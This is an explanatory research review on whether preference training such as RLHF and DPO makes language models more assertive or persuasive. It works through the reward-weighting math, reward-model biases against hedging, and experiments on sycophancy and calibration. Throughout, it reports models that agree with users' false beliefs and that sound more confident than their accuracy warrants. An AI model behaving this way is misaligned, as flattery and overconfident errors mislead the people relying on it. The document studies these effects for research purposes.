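# Does preference optimization make language models more persuasive than their pretrained base models?

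## What is being compared, and how is persuasive style measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in several stages before release. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which can only continue text. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer questions by imitating example answers. Finally, preference optimization trains the model towards the answers that people like best. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

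People like correct answers, but they may also like answers that sound confident, argue well and are long, and a rater in a hurry can't always tell these from correct ones. Preference optimization, the last round of training, might therefore make models more persuasive than they were after the earlier rounds, even when their answers are wrong. This is easy to test badly, either by comparing the wrong models or by measuring something that only resembles persuasion.

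### One question through three stages

OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, its first product trained with RLHF, in the January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. The post shows how GPT-3, the base model, responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution, without explaining the moon landing.

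The model was working correctly. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Lines like that prompt appear in lists on the web, so more of the list is a good prediction.

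Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), changes which continuations are likely. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers by hand, and trained GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but in the new training text every request is followed by an attempt to fulfil it. For the moon question, a contractor would write a few sentences about astronauts, and the model would learn to produce similar answers. OpenAI's post prints no answer from this intermediate model, although it is the most important one for isolating the effect of preferences. An instruction-tuned model has copied the contractors' format and tone, but it has had no signal that one acceptable answer is better than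 another.

Preference training adds a signal about which answers people prefer. Lambert's slides use the same moon question with two candidate answers. In one, the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969". In the other, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around and come home safely. A rater with a six-year-old in mind will presumably pick the rocket answer for the way it is written, since the Apollo answer is no less accurate. Training uses thousands of such choices. InstructGPT's answer to the prompt began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

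### From human choices to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the data pile up quickly. With these comparisons they trained a reward model: a language model with its last layer swapped out, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests:

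$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer to the second. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probability unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

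The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only as far as raters notice it and care about it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The signal is also noisy. Two training labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose ratings they had not been trained on.

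One way to use these preferences is proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. In each round, the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the instruction-tuned model it started from, a difference measured by KL divergence. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

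Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on the stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly get more weight. DPO and RLHF have the same mathematical target, a reweighted version of the starting model.

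In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. This involves no training, so researchers can vary N to change how strongly the reward model selects without changing the language model.

### Three things that "persuasive" can mean

Assertiveness is how certain an answer sounds. "The war ended in 1648" is more assertive than "I think the war ended around 1648", and both could be right. The simplest way to score it is to count hedges ("perhaps", "might") and boosters ("clearly", "certainly") per hundred words. These counts are easy to reproduce but ignore context. For example, "it is certainly possible" contains a booster but asserts almost nothing. Human raters or a second language model can instead grade how sure the text sounds, or the experimenter can ask the model for its confidence in percent. None of these measures is the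 same as the probability that the model assigns to its answer internally. A model can assign an answer a 40% probability and still state it without a hedge, so the reader can't tell from the wording how uncertain the answer is.

Argumentative persuasiveness is how far a text changes what its readers believe or accept. The direct way to measure it is to ask people how strongly they agree with a claim, show them the text, ask again, and compare the shift with that of a control group who read something irrelevant. When a question has a known answer, a simpler design is to show evaluators the model's answer and have them accept or reject it. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accept. Asking people or an automatic judge which of two texts is "more convincing" is a weaker substitute, because it collects opinions about persuasiveness instead of measuring whether anyone changed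 their mind.

Justification length is the number of words or tokens an answer uses to support its conclusion. Measuring it requires deciding whether to count greetings, restatements of the question and hidden reasoning. Token counts also differ between model families, which split words differently. Base models are a bigger problem because they can keep writing after they have answered. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, for roughly 140 words in total. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that has been through RLHF and other post-training, answers the same prompt in 26 words. A simple word count would show that post-training made the answer five times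 shorter, but none of the base model's extra words were justification.

Automatic judges are popular for measuring persuasive style because they are cheap, but they need checking against people. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, ran such a check for a different rhetorical habit, explaining by analogy. A language model graded answers from 1 to 5 for the quality of their analogies, and 15 people then graded a subset with the same rubric, without knowing how each answer was produced. The rank correlation between people and judge was 0.66, and both put the conditions in the same order. But people gave literal explanations an average of 1.32, while the judge's averages for literal answers from the same three models, over a larger set of questions, were between 2.66 and 2.79. So a judge can get the order right and still be a poor guide to the size of an effect. The usual judges are also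 chat models that have been through preference training themselves, so they may share the stylistic preferences being studied.

A fourth thing to measure is approval, a rater's judgment that an answer is good or correct, whether or not it is. Studies of preference training report it far more often than the other three. Ouyang and colleagues measured approval when they found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. A reader can prefer an answer because it is polite and on topic without believing anything new afterwards.

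### Holding correctness fixed

Accuracy also changes during training, and not always in one direction. OpenAI's post gives scores for all three stages of InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPT-3 scored 0.22, the instruction-tuned model 0.21 and InstructGPT 0.41. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the rate of made-up content was 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the instruction-tuned model and 17% for InstructGPT. Compared with instruction tuning alone, preference training improved accuracy on the first measure and reduced it on the second. So if readers believe InstructGPT's answers more often, that alone doesn't show that its rhetoric is more persuasive.

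Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose that readers judge 100 answers from each of three models:

| Model | Right answers | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accepted in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) | 60 |
| Preference-optimized, more accurate | 70 | 56 (80%) | 12 (40%) | 68 |
| Preference-optimized, more convincing | 50 | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) | 75 |

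Readers accept more answers overall from both preference-optimized models than from the starting model. The first model improves only because it is right more often, since readers accept its right answers and its wrong answers at the same rates as before. Only the second is more persuasive independently of correctness, as the middle two columns show. A rise in acceptance of right answers alone would be good, because clearer explanations help readers recognize the truth, but a rise in the false positive rate is worrying.

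Even this comparison can be confounded by differences in accuracy. A more accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes cluster on hard questions, where readers are easier to fool. Its false positive rate could rise even if its style stayed the same. Studies can avoid this by comparing answers to the same question where both models are right or both are wrong, or by telling every model which conclusion to defend.

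A model that knows more has good reason to hedge less, so a fair test of assertive style also compares answers that are either both right or both wrong.

### The experiment one would like to see

Researchers can compare checkpoints of one pretrained model saved after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after preference optimization. They also need a control checkpoint that gets extra instruction tuning instead of the preference stage, in case any further training has the same effect. All the checkpoints get the same prompts with known answers, under the same sampling settings and length limits. Readers who don't know which model wrote each answer see the answers in random order, and researchers record what the readers believe before and after. They score wording and length separately, then compare the checkpoints within right answers and within wrong ones.

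On the training side, the InstructGPT study comes fairly close to the comparison needed here. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate outputs from GPT-3, the instruction-tuned model and the PPO model on the same prompts, with each model at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). Rated quality rose from each model to the next. The labelers gave preferences and quality grades, plus a few extra labels such as whether the answer made things up. But the study did not test whether wrong answers from the PPO model fooled more people than wrong answers from the instruction-tuned one.

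Their results also show that much of the gap between a base model and a chat model has nothing to do with rhetoric. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the best prefix they found, the rate at which labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%, so a good part of InstructGPT's advantage came from attempting the task.

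The first reason the full experiment is rare is that base models often don't answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that nobody can treat a base model's output as a real attempt at a right answer. Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong solution to explain the mistake. A base model that continues a quiz question with a wrong option and then explains why it is wrong has predicted that kind of text quite well, so it makes little sense to ask how hard it tried to convince the reader. Prefixes with worked examples help, but the base model tends to copy the examples' tone and length. Most researchers avoid these problems by comparing a preference-optimized model with its starting model, which has usually had instruction tuning. This comparison isolates the preference stage better, but it leaves out whatever instruction tuning had already done to the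 style.

The term "base model" is also ambiguous. Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines this stage as training on a mix of general text and more specialized material, such as code, mathematics and, often, instruction-formatted data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses "base model" for the checkpoint before mid-training, while *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses it for the checkpoint after about 355 billion tokens of pretraining and 18 billion of mid-training. Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" for the instruction-tuned model, which can already answer questions. In an abstract, a change "relative to the base model" could therefore refer to any of three comparisons. From here on, "base model"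 means a model that has only been pretrained on text prediction, and "starting model" means the checkpoint from which a study began preference training, whatever the study calls it.

Strict definitions don't help if the pretraining data already contain the behaviour. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that instruction data making up around 1% of the mid-training samples can greatly reduce the instruction tuning needed later. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which its developers branched two runs from one checkpoint late in pretraining and put 7% instruction data into only one. That run gained roughly 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Neither result concerns persuasion, but both suggest that a little instruction data can change a supposedly raw model considerably. Xu notes that the Qwen-2.5 base models had such data in pretraining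 and the Gemma-2 ones did not, so comparing base and chat models tests something different in each family.

The web has also been filling up with chatbot text since 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that we cannot rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively uncontaminated. Such training would make a base model sound more like a chat model and so shrink the measured gap between them. If a study with a recent base model finds no difference in style, preference optimization may have had no effect on style, or the base model may have already learned the style from chatbots trained that way.

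## How can training on approval increase a style that raters like?

Preference optimization can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. For example, if raters slightly prefer answers that sound sure, a model trained on their choices can end up sounding much surer than before, even if the raters still reward good content most of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on approval increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe even when it is false. Extending the result to assertive style requires no change to the mathematics, because the main theorem holds for any property of an answer that can be scored on a bounded scale. The paper's experiments and its evidence about what raters like do not extend to assertive style.

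### The model that training aims for

RLHF rewards high-scoring answers and penalizes distance from the starting model. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the same for the trained model, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. Training looks for the $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

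The first term is the average reward, and the KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the trained model's answers. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given departure from $\pi_0$.

To find the best $\pi$, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. More probability on an answer earns its reward but costs $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in penalty, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum no such move can help, so reward minus cost must be equal across all answers. Solving for $\pi$ gives

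$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the starting model's average of $e^{\beta r}$ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal trained model is therefore the starting model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. If one answer scores a unit higher than another, its odds against the other go up by a factor of $e^\beta$.

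Papers use the symbol $\beta$ in two opposite ways. Here it is optimization strength, so a larger $\beta$ means a harder push towards reward. Shapira and colleagues and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also use it this way. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues attach $\beta$ to the penalty, so their weight is $e^{r/\beta}$ and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker push. A DPO setting of 0.1 corresponds to a strength of 10 here. Either value is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ as defined here.

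Shapira and colleagues call $\pi_0$ the "base policy", though it is usually the instruction-tuned model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

### When a style becomes more common

Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded score for an answer, such as the fraction of its sentences that contain a hedge. Under the trained model, the average of $g$ equals the starting model's average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the starting average leaves a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

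$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

So training increases a trait exactly when, among the starting model's own answers to a prompt, those with more of the trait tend to get more weight. It doesn't matter why they earn higher reward. Raters may enjoy assertive prose, or assertive answers may earn more reward because they are right more often. The model becomes more assertive overall in both cases.

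The condition is simpler when each answer either has the trait or lacks it. Let $p$ be the share of assertive answers at the start and $p'$ the share after training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among assertive answers and $m_0$ the average among the rest. Then

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The right-hand version expresses the same fact as odds, which makes it easier to calculate with. Assertiveness rises if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and falls if it is smaller. When $\beta$ is small, the direction of change depends on whether assertive answers have the higher average reward.

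Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Assertive answers make up 30% of the starting model's samples, and each earns exactly 1 unit more reward than a hedged answer. The starting odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. At $\beta = 1$ training multiplies them by 2.72, which gives 1.16, or a share of 54%. At $\beta = 3$ the multiplier is about 20 and the share reaches 90%. The same settings do different things to a rarer or a more common style:

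| Assertive share at the start | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 30% | 54% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.7% |

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains the pattern because it is close to zero when the starting model nearly always or nearly never sounds assertive. The model's responses then vary little in assertiveness, so the reward can't shift the style much. A style with a starting share of zero stays at zero, which matters for whether preference training can create rhetorical habits.

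Best-of-N has its own version of the identity. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if all $N-1$ other draws score below it, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$. The change in the trait is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

Best-of-4 sampling draws four answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny reward gap can have as much effect as a huge one. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are assertive, the rest are hedged, and assertive answers always rank higher. The user then gets a hedged answer only if all four draws are hedged, which has a probability of $0.7^4$, or 24%. The other 76% of the time, the user gets an assertive answer. Real rewards also depend on content, so some hedged answers outrank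 assertive ones and the effect is smaller.

### Better accuracy doesn't prevent it

Raters also reward correct answers, which might limit the increase in assertiveness. We can test this by extending the example so that a correct answer earns extra reward regardless of how it sounds. Half of the starting model's answers are correct, and 30% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones are assertive.

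| | Right answers | Assertive share of wrong answers | Assertive and wrong, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| β = 1, no reward for being right | 50% | 54% | 27% |
| β = 1, 1 unit for being right | 73% | 54% | 14% |
| β = 3, 1 unit for being right | 95% | 90% | 4% |

At $\beta = 1$, the share of wrong answers that are assertive rises from 30% to 54% whether or not accuracy improves. No wrong answer receives the correctness reward, so that reward doesn't change how common assertive answers are among the wrong ones. An increase in accuracy is therefore not evidence against the amplification of assertiveness.

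The last column shows that when training also rewards correctness, users see slightly fewer confident errors than before training at $\beta = 1$, and far fewer at $\beta = 3$, because there are fewer errors of any kind. But tone becomes a less useful warning sign. After training at $\beta = 3$, only 10% of the wrong answers are hedged, down from 70% before training.

In real models, hedging is correlated with correctness. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that the models it tested hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. This correlation changes the starting share of unhedged answers but not the multiplier. If 75% of a starting model's wrong answers were unhedged, a one-unit bonus at $\beta = 1$ would raise that share to 89%.

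The important assumption is that wrong answers also earn the assertiveness bonus. If raters noticed confident errors and marked them down more than hedged ones, training would make errors sound less sure.

### How rater preferences get into the reward

The Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section can also be used to calculate the reward gap from raters' choices. If raters choose one answer over another with probability $P$, the gap is $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. The one-unit bonus in the example corresponds to raters picking the assertive answer about 73% of the time, and a 60% preference corresponds to a bonus of 0.41 units.

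Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a large increase in assertive answers. If the preference is the same in every pair, training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by the raters' preference odds raised to the power $\beta$. A 60% preference means odds of 1.5. If 30% of answers are assertive before training, the share rises to 39% at $\beta = 1$, 59% at $\beta = 3$, and 96% at $\beta = 10$, which corresponds to a DPO setting of 0.1.

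Preferences usually differ from pair to pair, so Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. They prove that this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups of answers, assuming unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model, and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If the choices fit the formula badly, the average can have the opposite sign from the difference in mean reward, as they show with a four-answer example.

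How often raters pick the assertive answer isn't enough to predict whether training will make the model more assertive, even when the formula fits. Suppose, in an example adapted from one of the paper's proofs, that 95% of assertive answers beat hedged ones 60% of the time, while the other 5% overclaim so badly that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters still pick the assertive answer in 57% of pairs. But the overclaiming answers lose so heavily that they pull the average log-odds of an assertive answer winning slightly below zero, so very weak optimization makes the model a little less assertive. With stronger optimization, at $\beta = 1$, training has nearly eliminated the overclaiming answers, and the assertive share has risen from 30% to 38%.

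More data doesn't remove a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes independent errors, which shrink as comparisons accumulate, from a systematic shift, which can persist into the reward model. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that preference labels determine the raters' biases only up to a common offset. Comparing raters can show that one likes confident prose more than another does, but if all raters like it equally, their choices look the same as they would if confident prose were better.

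The best-known evidence that raters favor agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which used 23 features of each answer pair to predict which answer people preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this finding. Across three datasets, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate.

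The evidence on assertiveness suggests that raters dislike hedging more than they like emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with strengtheners such as boosters, and -1.86 to hedged statements. Human raters similarly penalized hedges, and they picked plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. Training on these preferences should therefore make a model hedge less, but not necessarily use more words like "certainly".

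Newer reward models have the bias too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions with known answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. All five reward models they tested scored plain wrong answers above hedged ones significantly more often than not. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. In a similar test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models gave the same answer a higher reward when it was followed by a higher confidence score, even if raters had originally rejected that answer.

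These tests bear directly on the assumption about wrong answers. In the settings they covered, the bonus for sounding sure did extend to errors.

### What the sycophancy experiments measured

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps using SycophancyEval, a dataset that adds pressure from the user to ordinary factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had an instruction-tuned model write 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. They then scored the answers with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

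The agreeing answers had the higher average reward score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, so by the same theory optimization should reduce sycophancy there.

To check this, they ran best-of-N on a separate instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. The rate of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and fell on the others. They used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers, so this result isn't very surprising, but it does show that gaps measured on one model's scripted answers can predict how sycophancy changes in another model's unscripted ones. A PPO-trained version of the Llama model was also more sycophantic than its starting model across the full set of prompts. This is consistent with the mechanism, but the comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints and doesn't isolate the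 reward gap as the cause.

The experiment has a confound that matters for persuasive style, because an instruction to support the user may change an answer's tone as well as its content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may favour assertiveness or reduced hedging for their own sake, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Part of the gap they attribute to agreement could therefore be a preference for style, though it's hard to guess how much. In the muscle example they print, the correction, which opens with "Actually, the correct answer is No", is if anything more assertive than the agreeing answer, which opens with "Yes, you're basically right".

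### Correcting the reward

If the reward gap causes the drift, subtracting the gap should stop it. Shapira and colleagues look for the model that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum while being no more sycophantic than the starting model. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary RLHF reaches it if the reward for agreeing with a false belief falls by

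$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $m_1/m_0$ equals $e^\beta$, so $\lambda$ is 1. The penalty cancels the extra unit of reward, so the assertive share stays at 30%. The reward still ranks answers within each group, so the model keeps most of what it learned from raters. Because a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, the paper also derives a version with a single $\lambda$ that keeps sycophancy unchanged on average across prompts.

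The correction is harder to apply to assertiveness. The sycophancy penalty covers only prompts that contain a false belief, where agreement is always bad. Penalizing all assertiveness would also reduce it in right answers, where it is fine. To penalize it only in wrong answers, a developer would need to know which answers are wrong, and could then just reward correctness.

The method of Fein and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it. Afterwards, every reward model scored plain wording higher on questions it had ranked correctly without hedges, and hedged wording higher on questions it had ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. But they did not train a language model using the corrected reward.

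Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training either, but they point to earlier work on a similar penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe to detect sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracted the probe's output from the reward. Optimizing for the new reward made several open models less sycophantic.

Fixing one trait can make another worse, however. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with a reward that included a penalty for length. As they raised the penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%, so it became more overconfident. Hedging takes extra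 words, so a length penalty discourages it.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The drift doesn't have to keep growing with $\beta$, even in theory. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample, which we illustrate with our own numbers. Suppose every assertive answer gets a reward of 1 and hedged answers get 0, except for one hedged answer in a hundred that is outstanding and gets 5. Assertive answers have the higher average reward, so weak optimization raises their share from 30% to 39% at $\beta = 0.5$. Their share then falls to 32% at $\beta = 1$ and 1.4% at $\beta = 2$, because exponential weighting gives the few outstanding answers nearly all the probability. This reversal can happen even with a perfect reward model, unlike reward over-optimization, in which a model exploits the reward model's errors.

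The identity for best-of-N holds exactly, apart from ties, but training only approximates the optimal model. Reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and PPO runs stop long before sampling every possible answer. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that raises the reward on one prompt can change the style of its answers to another.

Lamparth and colleagues' experiment shows that the result of a real training run can differ greatly from the formula's prediction. Their reward model was one of the five that scored plainly stated wrong answers above hedged ones. They set the KL penalty to 0.02, a strength of 50 in the notation used here, so a one-unit bonus would multiply the odds of a trait by $e^{50}$. Yet without the length penalty, 600 steps of training left the model's stated confidence unchanged. Perhaps its sampled answers varied too little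 in confidence for the bias to have much effect, or perhaps better content in other answers cancelled the bonus. The run may also have ended far from the optimum.

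## Do preference-optimized models sound more certain?

Studies usually find preference-optimized models more certain than the models they started from. Most of this evidence, though, concerns numerical confidence rather than the wording that readers mostly see.

### Assertiveness at equal quality

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared the tone of MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct, two sizes of Cohere's Command, and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. To vary the tone, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before some of the prompts. The four instructions were to "Respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, and to use complex language.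 One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and a separate group rated their assertiveness and complexity.

Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, which doesn't show which one affects the other. Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors in assertive answers. The average quality and assertiveness scores for each model and preamble are more relevant here. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 was more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B seemed the most modest. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF improved Llama 2's answers but may have increased their assertiveness even more.

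The researchers rightly call this evidence preliminary. They acknowledge that the models' training details are not directly comparable, and they leave a test with equivalent base models to future work. Command 52B is four times the size of Llama 2 13B and comes from a different developer, Cohere. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so both models had some preference training. The main difference the researchers identify is that Llama 2's training scored answers the model generated during training, while Command's did not.

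The preambles could also have produced part of the gap. Llama 2 followed them more dramatically than the other models did, and its quality ratings tended to fall further when it did. An answer that overdoes the requested assertiveness scores high for assertiveness but lower for quality, so on the plot it looks too assertive for its quality. In the paper's printed example without a preamble, Llama 2 is less assertive than Command. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command gives a recipe, while Llama 2 warns that making it at home "may not be legal in all jurisdictions" and advises against trying.

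### Hedging by training stage

*Relying on the Unreliable* comes closer to the comparison we want because it includes GPT-3 models from three stages of training: davinci (a base model), text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF). Each model answered multiple-choice exam questions under various instructions, most of which asked it to express how certain it was. The researchers searched the answers for hedges and for strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain".

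The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model did the opposite, so instruction tuning doesn't account for the change here. Llama 2 also shifted towards strengtheners between its base and chat versions, but the chat versions had both instruction tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) still used more hedges than strengtheners.

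This is consistent with the same paper's reward scores, even though those favoured plain statements. A prompt that asks for an expression of certainty more or less rules out a plain statement, and strengtheners earn more reward than hedges. Without such a prompt, only about 5% of the answers from nine deployed chat models contained any marker of certainty or doubt, so most chat answers sound sure because they lack hedges. In a small experiment, people also treated plain statements as certain, relying on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones.

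The stage comparison doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the RLHF model may have hedged less partly because more of its answers were right. The three GPT-3 models were also commercial products, so outsiders can't check that they differ only in the training stage. Across the nine deployed models, the wording gave some indication of correctness, but strengthened answers were still right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers.

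### What calibration measures

With numerical confidence, we can check directly whether a model is surer than it should be. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

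$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and exact in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, so it is 9 points.

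A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for finding errors. If it reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

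Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, from how often it repeats an answer across many samples, or from a confidence score it generates when prompted. Only the generated score appears in the text of an answer.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* compared instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B before and after preference optimization (PPO for Llama, DPO for Tülu). The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence after each one from 0 to 10. Their ratings were spread over the scale before preference optimization and mostly near the top afterward.

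Higher confidence would be justified if accuracy had risen to match. In the paper's larger test, on six datasets with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy, but expected calibration error (ECE) still rose, meaning that stated confidence matched actual accuracy less closely. AUROC fell, so confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct.

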